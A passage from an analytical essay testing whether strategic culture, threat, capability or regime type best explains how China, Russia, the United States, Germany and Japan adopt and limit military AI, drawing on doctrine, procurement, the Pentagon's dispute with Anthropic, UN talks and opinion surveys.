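| Robots | Robots will spread to every part of the battlefield | Uncrewed and autonomous weapons will do more of the fighting |
| Information | Superiority in information decides wars | The contest will move to the enemy's thinking, and the side with superior intelligence will win |
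| Military power | AI will change its quality | AI will change its nature and could let China leap ahead |
| Military organisation | – | Changing groups of people and small machines will replace large platforms |
| Peace and war | – | Economic, cyber and psychological pressure will blur the boundary |
| Stronger opponents | AI offers cheap ways to offset their advantages | – |
| Nuclear deterrence | AI could strengthen or undermine it | – |
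| Sovereignty | A great power must control its own information technology | – |

The Chinese military expects AI to bring about a form of war it calls "intelligentised warfare". In Chinese theory, this will succeed "informatised" warfare, in which networks of sensors and precision weapons paralyse the enemy's command system. In intelligentised warfare, commanders and machines would reason together as a "hybrid intelligence". Two Chinese authors, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, expect three phases: AI does routine work such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, small swarms fight with less and less human supervision around the 2050s, and general AI commands whole formations at an unspecified later date.

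Russian writers also predict a revolution, and some estimate that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. But they mostly fit AI into older ideas about automated command, information warfare and deterrence. They give it a supporting role in command and hardly discuss how it might change military organisation. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russians treat AI as an important tool, while the Chinese expect it to transform war.

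Chinese officers wrote more ambitiously about AI than Russian officers did, although Adamsky's account of earlier weapons would lead us to expect the boldest theories from Russia. Russian officers did write about AI before their army had much of it. The two countries' shared Marxist heritage can't explain why Chinese officers were more ambitious either, since theorists in both countries learned to treat forms of war as products of material conditions.

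Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain much of the difference in ambition between Chinese and Russian writing on military AI. Chinese writers see a chance to overtake the United States, while Russian writers more often see a threat to their country's existing standing. China also has a much larger AI industry, so its officers can more plausibly imagine an army built around AI. Regime type may contribute too, because the Communist Party and the military leadership officially define the prevailing form of war, and an officer who writes enthusiastically about the next form is following the official line. Position and capability therefore explain the difference in ambition better than inherited beliefs about force do. Culture better explains some of the vocabulary, such as the Russian emphasis on information superiority, which is older than the interest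 in AI.

We should also be careful about inferring plans from journals. Puranen and Kukkola note that the Russian defence ministry spent the 2010s preparing for high-technology limited wars and nuclear deterrence, regardless of what its theorists were writing about. In 2022, the ministry adopted a concept for using AI. China has published no strategy devoted to military AI, and its current strategic guidelines still describe war as informatised.

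### The United States as yardstick

Russian and Chinese writers measure their own forces against the American military. Puranen and Kukkola think that if the United States changed its views on AI, thinking in both countries would probably change too.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety mention the United States, which is named more often than all other foreign countries combined.

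The first article, published in 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after three events abroad. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, which relied on technologies such as AI to preserve the American military advantage. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and the White House published two reports on AI policy. China issued a national AI plan in July 2017, which some analysts found very similar to the American reports in aims and details.

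A threat model explains why Chinese officers took up military AI in 2015 and not in 2005 better than old Chinese beliefs about force, which can't explain the timing. Waltz's argument that states copy the strongest military fits what the officers did next. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, described the fear behind their interest. He argued that a military that was late to adopt tanks or computer networks could still catch up, but one that fell behind in AI might never get the chance.

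*A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, a Russian study that uses a version of realism, reports a similar fear of a "generation gap" with American forces. Yet it finds that the two countries have the same number of advanced weapon systems under development. If so, Chinese officers may perceive a larger gap than actually exists, although the number of projects does not show how good the weapons are.

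The Lancaster sample consists of articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title, whose writers tend to be enthusiasts. The articles are also public, so they may differ from what the military says in private, and they stop in 2022. Still, the imitation they document makes it harder to identify a national tradition in Chinese doctrine. Chinese plans for small, changing groups of people and machines resemble an American concept called mosaic warfare, so an analyst who traced them to Sunzi would be mistaking Pentagon ideas for ancient Chinese ones. China is also apparently building its own version of the American network for linking sensors and weapons across the services.

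### Russian adaptation in Ukraine

Of the three states, only Russia has used AI in a long war against a capable army. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) examines the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, often on guns, radars and air-defence launchers worth millions. The manufacturer, ZALA, used smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules for autonomous targeting. According to Ruzic, ZALA's engineers took reports directly from operators and responded within weeks. They extended the weapon's range, fitted heavier warheads and improved its video link.

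The Lancet's degree of autonomy is uncertain. Ruzic asserts that it selects targets without meaningful human review, but outsiders can hardly check this. The 77.7% hit rate that Ruzic reports is a Russian claim. In 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still called AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war.

Russian units also use simple programs for single tasks. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates ranges and firing data, and ZOV Maps shows units where they are. In 2025 Russia began collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale to improve its tactics.

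Russian theorists have favoured automated command systems since Soviet times, and recent writers in military journals wanted a "Unified Information Space" for the entire armed forces. Soldiers instead got inexpensive tools that worked on their own. Someone forecasting Russian conduct from doctrine would have expected improvements at headquarters first and might have missed the ones at the front.

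Ruzic attributes the Russian approach to constraint. Sanctions made the best chips hard to obtain, and the war favored cheap weapons that engineers could change quickly. Ruzic argues that any military could in theory adopt the Russian, Western or Chinese approach, so these are not merely national characteristics. But Ruzic accepts that shortages can also weaken an army by cutting it off from important technology or talent. If constraint can explain both success and failure, a forecaster needs to know beforehand which to expect. The same problem arises when a culture contains several traditions. Grantland and colleagues report that Russian officials have admitted to being about one and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

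Ukraine moved in the same direction as Russia, despite having much better access to Western parts and money. Its Bumblebee drones, which can complete an attack autonomously, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and a government programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. The similarity suggests that the war drove both countries' choices, but it doesn't rule out culture, because both armies descend from the Soviet one.

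Russia's change over time is better evidence. It had much the same generals and military traditions in 2021 as in 2023, but by 2023 it was losing equipment daily and needed replacements that worked. Threat best explains how fast Russia adapted, and capability explains why the results were so cheap. Culture or regime type might explain a smaller difference, which is that Ukraine relies heavily on volunteers and public donations to equip its units. A government that distrusts independent organisations would find this harder to tolerate.

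### Chinese purchases and doubts

China has the most ambitious doctrine of the three but the least evidence of use. Grantland and colleagues list several recent projects. Military engineers are training an AI to coordinate attacks by dozens of drones and four-legged "robot wolves". In early 2025 the state-owned arms company Norinco revealed an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. A military-funded AI designs the electrical systems of warships. Ruzic describes a demonstration off the city of Zhuhai in March 2026, in which a group of uncrewed boats jointly patrolled and intercepted other vessels.

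These examples show that China can build such systems, but not how many its units have or whether they would work in war. Grantland and colleagues stress that none of these systems has seen combat. They cite a Brookings Institution report by Elsa Kania, who concluded that outsiders could not say with high confidence whether China had fielded any weapons with greater autonomy.

Capability explains much of the gap between China's doctrine and its known use of military AI. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese planners hope to make 70% of the semiconductor supply chain domestic by 2028. China has also had no recent war in which to test its equipment. We therefore don't need to assume cultural reluctance to explain why intelligentised warfare remains mostly a plan.

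Payne's doubts about Chinese innovation look weaker now that Norinco can use a capable Chinese model from DeepSeek. An analyst who had expected traditions of conformity to keep Chinese AI well behind would have underestimated what the Chinese military could buy at home. However, Payne's doubts were not a precise forecast, and someone could still describe DeepSeek's success as skilful imitation.

Ruzic thinks China's main advantage is institutional. The state moves commercial AI into military use through established channels, sets technical standards centrally and supports the industry for years at a time. This advantage would come more from regime type than from beliefs about force. However, Ruzic inferred it from outside indicators, and the Chinese authors in the Lancaster study saw AI advancing rapidly in civilian life while the military lagged behind. That is hard to reconcile with a smooth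 transfer from civilian to military use, at least up to 2022.

Chinese writers also disagree about how far to trust AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of the few sceptics in the Lancaster sample, warned that adopting it hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". By contrast, Wang Ronghui set out a theory of "dissipative warfare" in the military's official newspaper in 2023 and 2025. It aims to throw an enemy's military, political and economic systems into disorder by sensing, deciding and acting faster. Ruzic thinks Wang sees the West's human review of AI decisions as a delay to exploit.

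Chinese commanders may delegate a great deal to machines if Wang's view prevails, or wait years to do so if Li and Du's does. We cannot infer from either view what rules Chinese units follow today, and an analyst who chose Wang's because it sounded more foreign would risk exaggerating the difference between China and the West. On present evidence, we cannot say that any theory has correctly predicted how much the Chinese military delegates.

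### American purchases and the rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has been more open about its plans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now named, ordered it to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). His memorandum set up seven projects, including a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a project to develop AI agents that help manage battles. He also promised about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models through the GenAI.mil platform, and told officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the danger that a model does not do quite what its users intend.

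Hegseth evidently expected resistance. He created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he ordered a budget review of exercises that did not make meaningful use of AI. These measures fit the civilian intervention that Posen describes, although no military defeat or sudden scare prompted them. They also suggest that service habits still mattered, since Hegseth would have had little need to threaten budgets if the services already agreed with him.

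The memorandum is a plan, so it does not show what American forces use, but some systems are known to be in service. Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, supported the war against Islamic State. Grantland and colleagues report that American forces also used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though they add that nobody has confirmed the details.

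The early American purchases match the cultural expectation, but a capability model predicts them just as well, because the leading AI companies are American and the Pentagon can afford their products. The difference in how quickly software and weapons are adopted fits the capability model better. Ruzic reports that American defence programmes typically take five to ten years to deploy, whereas Hegseth wanted new general-purpose models deployed in a month. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict this difference, since a chatbot requires much less reorganisation than a new weapon does.

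The American rules on delegation changed less between 2012 and 2023 than they appeared to. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. Officials mainly clarified a vague review process so that weapon developers could follow it.

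In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rapid update of the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a 90-day mandate to rewrite it. In a letter to Hegseth, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

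Such a rewrite could change how much the military delegates to weapons, even without new equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

### From the 2023 declaration to the dispute with Anthropic

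American policy on limiting military AI offers a good test of the idea that national culture changes slowly. In February 2023, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration was not legally binding, and American officials described responsible use as "a shared challenge" (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). It includes commitments to international law, oversight, rigorous testing and safeguards, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023). By mid-November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023).

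Less than three years later, the Pentagon objected to limits an American company had placed on its own product. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth criticised "utopian idealism" and told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, drawing on the later court opinion.

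Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The main events were:

- On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
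- On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

The 180-day period suggests that Claude had become hard to replace quickly. The court's majority held that the department had "ample support" for judging that continued use of Claude was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

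Someone forecasting from strategic culture in 2023 might have seen the declaration as an expression of American respect for law and expected similar policies in 2026. That forecast would have been wrong, even though the United States had not lost a war or suffered any comparable shock to its culture. China was the main rival throughout, so a simple threat model doesn't explain the timing well either. AI models became far more capable, which helps explain why the Pentagon wanted them so urgently, but this could also have made officials more careful, and it doesn't explain why they turned against the language of responsibility.

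The change of government best explains the reversal. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, and his administration opposed many kinds of AI regulation, both civilian and military. Someone in 2023 could have usefully predicted that a Republican victory would weaken voluntary limits on military AI, but they would have needed to know the parties' positions more than American strategic culture.

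Defenders of strategic culture theory can reasonably reply that the deeper American habit of adopting new technology quickly did not change. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) partly supports them. It counts three such strategies in four years and notes that the Biden administration's version also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial models. The 2026 strategy left out ethical principles but did not explicitly abandon the existing preference for human control. Purchasing policy therefore changed less than public statements about limits.

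The reply supports a forecast about what states will buy, which capability also predicts, but not one about the limits they will set on use. A tradition of respect for law does not help much either. The 2023 declaration called for legal compliance and further safeguards, while the 2026 contract language made the law the only limit on use. Both policies are compatible with that tradition, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict which would be adopted.

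Bloomfield's idea of competing subcultures fits the episode better. Some American officials want voluntary limits, others regard them as an obstacle, and the election moved power from one group to the other. This account is plausible, but the election explains most of the change, and an analyst could predict the same result by comparing what the two parties say about regulation.

The dispute also involved AI developers, whom accounts of strategic culture often neglect. Farrell and Payne mention scientific communities as well as states, and Anthropic's refusal shows that the people who build a model may try to decide how soldiers use it. Their beliefs affected which product the Pentagon could buy. Such a refusal would probably be much riskier for a Chinese company because China has a different type of regime. But even in the United States, Anthropic could not make the government accept its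 limits.

### Two rivals decline the same document

In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign "Pathways to Action", a document on responsible military AI from a later summit in the series that began in The Hague. Grantland and colleagues report that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. Cultural reasoning had suggested that the United States would accept written rules and that China would at least support them in public.

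Threat and capability explain China's decision better than the American one. China is trying to catch up, and the United States had not accepted the limits either. But the United States was already a leader in AI when it promoted limits in 2023. The change of government again fits the American decision better. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that international efforts had promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Officials were using culture to justify a policy, much as second-generation strategic culture scholars would expect, but three years earlier other American officials had defended nearly the opposite policy as responsible leadership.

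Farrell and Payne's international level may prove more useful for predicting the allies' behavior. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and all the members of the European Union had endorsed the American declaration. If they had come to share its principles, they should keep them after Washington lost interest, but if they had mainly followed the United States as their protector, their commitment should weaken as American policy changes.

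## Germany, Japan and the limits states place on autonomous weapons

Scholars have long used Germany and Japan as the standard examples of countries whose cultures make them wary of force. Both lost the Second World War and accepted limits on their armed forces, and both endorsed the American declaration of 2023. If inherited beliefs shape military AI anywhere, they should shape the limits that such states accept. Threat and capability are poor guides to which states will refuse a weapon, since a state with enemies, money and engineers can still refuse one.

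Desch objected to the German and Japanese cases because restraint has few drawbacks for a state that someone else defends. The most useful evidence therefore comes from times when restraint put the state at a disadvantage.

### Germany's long refusal to arm its drones

German troops in Afghanistan began flying leased Israeli Heron drones in 2010. The drones carried cameras but no weapons, while American and British forces there flew armed ones. Thomas de Maizière, the defence minister, argued for armed drones from 2012, but successive governments put off the decision. In 2018 parliament funded a lease of the Heron TP, a larger model that can carry missiles, but the lease did not include missiles.

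The Social Democrats, the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, blocked the purchase again in December 2020. They wanted more public debate, although the defence ministry had held discussions on the subject that year. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of the party's leaders, said that only a very thin line separated protecting soldiers from killing by joystick.

Neither a threat model nor a capability model predicts Germany's decade of refusal. The missiles were cheap by the standards of a defence budget, and Israel was willing to supply them. American protection of German territory did not help a German patrol under fire in Afghanistan, so Desch's objection is weaker here than usual. Opponents also based their case on beliefs about force, which makes this some of the best evidence that culture can explain a weapons decision. But Merkel's Christian Democrats wanted the weapons and the Social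 Democrats did not, so a forecaster needed to know which party had a veto as well as what Germans generally believed.

The Social Democrats then won the 2021 election and changed their position. Their coalition agreement with the Greens and the Free Democrats, published that November, allowed the armed forces to arm drones to protect soldiers abroad but still rejected extrajudicial killings by drone. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022) reports that the agreement also committed the government to work for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "completely beyond the control of humans".

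Russia invaded Ukraine three months later. Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised to spend more than 2% of national income on defence and set up a special fund of €100 billion. In April 2022 parliamentary committees approved missiles for the Heron TP. The governing parties had agreed on the principle before the invasion, though people often describe the approval as a result of it.

Germany went further over the next four years. It tested loitering munitions in 2025, and in early 2026 parliament's budget committee approved orders from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. Helsing's HX-2 uses onboard AI to find and strike a target even if jamming cuts its radio link. The company says a person remains involved in every critical decision.

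### Scoring a German forecast from 2019

*Not smart enough*, a 2019 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, comes close to a dated cultural forecast of German military AI, though nobody published an actual one that year. It compared military thinking on AI in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Germany's 47-page national AI strategy gave one sentence to security and defence. Arms control was the only military aspect of AI that German officials seemed comfortable discussing in public. When the army's concept office published a paper on AI in land warfare that October, one author said privately that the ministry was not particularly pleased.

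France had made defence one of four priority sectors in its AI strategy and planned to spend €100 million a year on military AI research. ECFR thought some of the differences between the three countries had deep philosophical or cultural roots and would probably last for some time. The table extends that judgement to the five outcomes and compares the resulting forecasts with what Germany did. These forecasts were reconstructed afterwards, so hindsight may have made them neater than forecasts made at the time.

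| Outcome | Cultural forecast in 2019 | Germany by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and amount of buying | Few AI-enabled weapons, and late | Late, but with orders for loitering munitions once it started |
| First tasks | Analysing images, planning maintenance and other support | Strike weapons within about six years |
| Delegation to machines | A person decides on every lethal attack | Still official policy, though no war has tested it |
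| Doctrine and organisation | The government avoids publishing a strategy for military AI | The 2023 national security strategy does not discuss military AI |
| Limits accepted | Support for binding international rules | Support for a ban on some weapons and rules for the rest |

The strategic culture forecast predicts official policy well but purchases badly. A threat model would have predicted purchases better if the forecaster had expected Russia to start a large war. It would have been less accurate about the earlier refusal, which ended before that war began.

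A defender of strategic culture theory could legitimately attribute the special fund and the loitering munitions to a change in German culture in 2022, because a major war in Europe is the kind of shock that can alter a culture. That change can't explain the decision on armed drones, because the Social Democrats reversed their position in eleven months, before the invasion. Either their earlier refusal did not rest on a deep belief, or such beliefs can change faster than the theory allows.

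Showing that the culture changed would also require evidence other than the purchases. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides a little. It reports an early 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, which asked whether war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. On a scale from 1 to 7, Germans averaged 3.43, the lowest of the nine, while Americans averaged 5.04. Germans may have been even more reluctant in 2019, and ministers may have changed their minds when voters did not. But four years after the invasion of Ukraine, the German public was still unusually wary of war, while its government was ordering drones that crash into their targets.

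Germany's wariness therefore seems to have survived but to have influenced purchases less than a cultural forecaster would have expected. Saying that the culture changed mostly serves to save the theory from a failed prediction. The wariness may still influence what Germany uses the weapons for. The 2021 agreement accepted armed drones for protecting soldiers but rejected them for assassination, a distinction a forecaster could have predicted from what opponents had been saying for years.

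### Japan's different choice

Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and forbids the country to keep armed forces, though Japanese governments have read it as permitting self-defence. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) includes Bernhard Seidl's study of the Japanese debate. Seidl draws on the political scientist Andrew Oros, who describes a "security identity" with three rules: no traditional armed forces, no force except in self-defence and no part in foreign wars.

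Japan renounced autonomous weapons but did not campaign for a treaty against them. A forecaster who knew these rules in 2019 would probably have expected it to do both. Japan told a UN meeting in 2014 that it saw no need for lethal weapons wholly outside human control, and its position had hardly changed by 2023. But it preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding rules to a treaty. It also held that existing weapons involve people enough that they should not be regulated, which leaves it free to buy them. In March 2022 it joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Korea in a paper on good practice, while Germany was working with France towards a legal ban.

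Two countries with antimilitarist cultures thus disagreed on whether limits should be binding. Their neighbours and partners explain this better than their cultures do. Japan faces China and North Korea and depends on one ally, while Germany can work through the European Union with a large partner that also wants binding rules.

Japan's shortage of recruits also gives it a reason to want autonomous weapons. The defence ministry's 2019 white paper suggested that such weapons could save manpower and reduce human error, and officials have repeated the point in parliament. A capability model would predict this interest from population statistics alone. By 2026 the ministry was planning a coastal defence system, called SHIELD, built around large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines.

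Culture is easier to see among Japanese scientists. The Science Council of Japan, which represents them, declared in 1950 that they would never do research for war. In 2017 it urged institutes to account publicly for possible military uses of their work. The defence ministry has responded by funding technology with both civilian and military uses, which helps it avoid both budget limits and scientists' objections. The scientists' beliefs had more effect on how the ministry obtained technology than on whether it did.

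The claim that strategic culture changed is also easier to defend for Japan than for Germany. Seidl traces a gradual shift back to the early 1990s, when critics abroad mocked Japan for sending money instead of troops to the Gulf War. North Korea fired a missile over the Japanese islands in 1998, and in 2014 the government reinterpreted the constitution to let Japan help defend allies. Scholars had described the shift before the recent purchases, so a forecaster in 2019 could have allowed for it. But they would still have had to guess its speed and foresee that Komeito, a Buddhist-backed party that had pressed its partners for rules on "killer robots", would leave the government in October 2025.

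### What Germany, France and Britain mean by human control

European governments agree that people must remain responsible for lethal force. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes how they differ on what this requires.

Germany and France have promoted a "two-tier" approach since 2021. The first tier would legally ban weapons that nobody could use in accordance with the laws of war. The second would set rules to keep all other weapons with autonomous functions under human control. Germany holds that people must make life-and-death decisions, and that how much control they need depends on the weapon and the setting. It counts control built into the design as well as control during use. France is somewhat more permissive and accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people exercise enough control over the weapons' life cycle as a whole, including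 during programming and when setting the limits of a mission.

The United Kingdom prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it has not supported negotiations on a binding treaty. This position is closer to that of the United States than to Germany's or France's.

These positions forbid less than they seem to. Under the definition that France proposed in 2021 and Germany supported, a fully autonomous weapon must be able to change its own mission as well as choose and attack targets. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a five-kilometre square for half an hour and attack any tank it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, which most states in the talks support, because it selects and attacks targets by itself. France and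 Germany would class it as partially autonomous, since a person set the area and the type of target, and could buy it without contradicting their stated positions. Britain could do the same if it judged the officer's involvement appropriate.

The German limit is weak evidence for culture for the same reason. Germany is now threatened and capable, but few commanders want a weapon that rewrites its own orders, so Germany loses almost nothing by giving it up. Scholars who think states use culture to justify their policies would have expected Germany to reconcile its purchases with its principles in this way.

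The European comparison also tests the 2019 baseline, in which ECFR placed France and Germany at opposite ends of the European spectrum on military AI, with Britain in between. If attitudes to limits had followed the same order, France would have resisted a treaty most. Instead, France joined Germany and Britain stood apart. The Lieber Institute attributes the British approach partly to a "pragmatic strategic culture", but it defines that culture as a preference for operational advantage and flexible ethics, which is much the same as the policy it is supposed to explain. Britain's close military integration with the United States is a simpler explanation, and analysts can observe it separately from the policy.

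The Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic and eastern members of NATO also prefer flexible wording, which puts them closer to Britain's position than to Germany's. Many of these states are near Russia, as a threat model would predict, though the Netherlands is not.

Funding rules may eventually constrain these governments more than their definitions of autonomous weapons do. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, will not support lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over the choice of targets. But European projects rely heavily on American cloud services, software and components, so governments may struggle to enforce their own standards on everything they buy.

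### The UN talks

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Russia says that human control is essential but opposes new law. China supports regulation, but its definition covers only weapons that can change or expand their own mission, which would exempt nearly all the autonomous weapons that armed forces want.

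In July 2022, after Russia had boycotted one meeting and used it to justify the invasion of Ukraine, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought the group would very likely be declared a failure that summer. This clear forecast, based on great-power hostility, was wrong, as the group was still meeting in 2026. States may stay in such talks because leaving would look worse.

In September 2025 France, Germany and 37 other states declared that the group's latest draft text was good enough to begin negotiations. Britain did not join them. The declaration came eight months after Donald Trump returned to office, and it shows that two American allies, Germany and France, kept their commitments after Washington lost interest. However, both had adopted the two-tier approach before the United States issued its own declaration, so we cannot conclude that American leadership persuaded them to adopt it.

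The experts were to draft elements of a possible agreement, not negotiate a treaty, and report to a review conference in November 2026. Even if the conference decided to open negotiations, bargaining and ratification would take years, so no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force at the end of 2026.

### What 9,000 people think of military AI

If national cultures differ in how much they tolerate killing by machine, we might expect public opinion to differ too. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues is the best recent evidence. They preregistered their predictions, and the polling firm Ipsos then questioned adults online between late January and early March 2026.

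Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate. Three were non-lethal:

- finding enemy supply routes in satellite images;
- recommending safe evacuation routes;
- controlling drones that jam enemy communications.

The lethal uses gave AI increasing control:

- identifying targets for future air strikes;
- suggesting attacks during combat;
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

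The table gives average ratings for all six uses together and for the last one alone. It also shows, on scales from 1 to 7, how beneficial each public thinks AI is for society and how willing that public is to accept military force. Jungherr and colleagues advise treating comparisons between country averages as approximate.

| Country | All six uses | Fully autonomous lethal force | Benefits of AI | Acceptance of military force |
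|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.30 |
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 5.27 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 4.27 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.80 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 4.89 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.02 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 4.94 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one might have scored lower.

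Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in overall support, and differences between people within each country account for the rest. Germans rated the autonomous weapon just 0.16 points lower than Americans did, despite the two countries' very different military histories.

The best predictor of a person's support for military AI was how beneficial they thought AI was in general. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to accept force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, although it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous weapon. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents think their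 own country must not go without a dangerous technology.

The country averages show much the same pattern. People in China, Taiwan and Spain rate AI's benefits highest and are also the most tolerant of the autonomous weapon. Attitudes to force show no such relationship. Italians are the least willing to accept military force but rate the weapon higher than the French and Americans do, while the British are the second most willing and rate it lowest. Predictions based on Johnston's questions about conflict and violence would have ranked these publics' tolerance of the weapon in the wrong order, though nine countries are too few to be conclusive.

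The results also cast doubt on whether national attitudes to AI last. In 2019 ECFR cited polls in which 73% of French people viewed AI positively, while 74% of Germans worried that machines making decisions would remove the human element. By 2026 the French and Germans rated AI's benefits identically, and the French saw more risk in it. The polls asked different questions, but they suggest that French enthusiasm was not a lasting cultural trait.

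### Why public opinion is only indirect evidence

The people who act on a strategic culture are mainly officers and officials, and most of the public has never had to think about targeting software. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who gave no rating tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy in principle, so the averages may overstate public support.

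A view of AI that someone formed by using a chatbot is also different from an inherited belief about the use of force, and it might change with the next product or scandal. Strategic culture theory requires attitudes that last for decades, and a single survey cannot show whether an attitude has lasted that long.

General principles also predict specific judgements poorly. Germans gave an average of 6.17 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but 4.15 to a weapon that makes such decisions without human control. An analyst who had asked only about the principle would have expected them to reject the weapon overwhelmingly.

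Finally, governments do not simply follow public opinion. The British public is the least supportive of autonomous weapons in this survey, yet the British government is less willing than the French or German governments to negotiate a treaty against these weapons. Public unease may matter when a parliament has to approve a purchase, as it did in Germany, but a forecaster would need to know who can veto a decision in response to that unease.

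### Cadets and bad advice from AI

Future officers are closer to the people whose beliefs matter. In their draft text of May 2025, the UN experts asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested for this bias in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or under and had attended university.

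Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong and supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups were almost equally likely to reject correct AI advice, at 44.4% and 45.1%.

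The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but less convinced that it is more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing, a distinction the public did not make.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, which would fit the argument that a service shapes its members' beliefs. But West Point also selects its students, and these cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, they questioned the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI far more familiar. Every cadet was also at an American academy, while the comparison group came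 from nine countries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the Army from that of nationality. Repeating it at German, Japanese and Chinese academies would show whether officers in training resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots.

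## Does culture improve a forecast about advanced AI?

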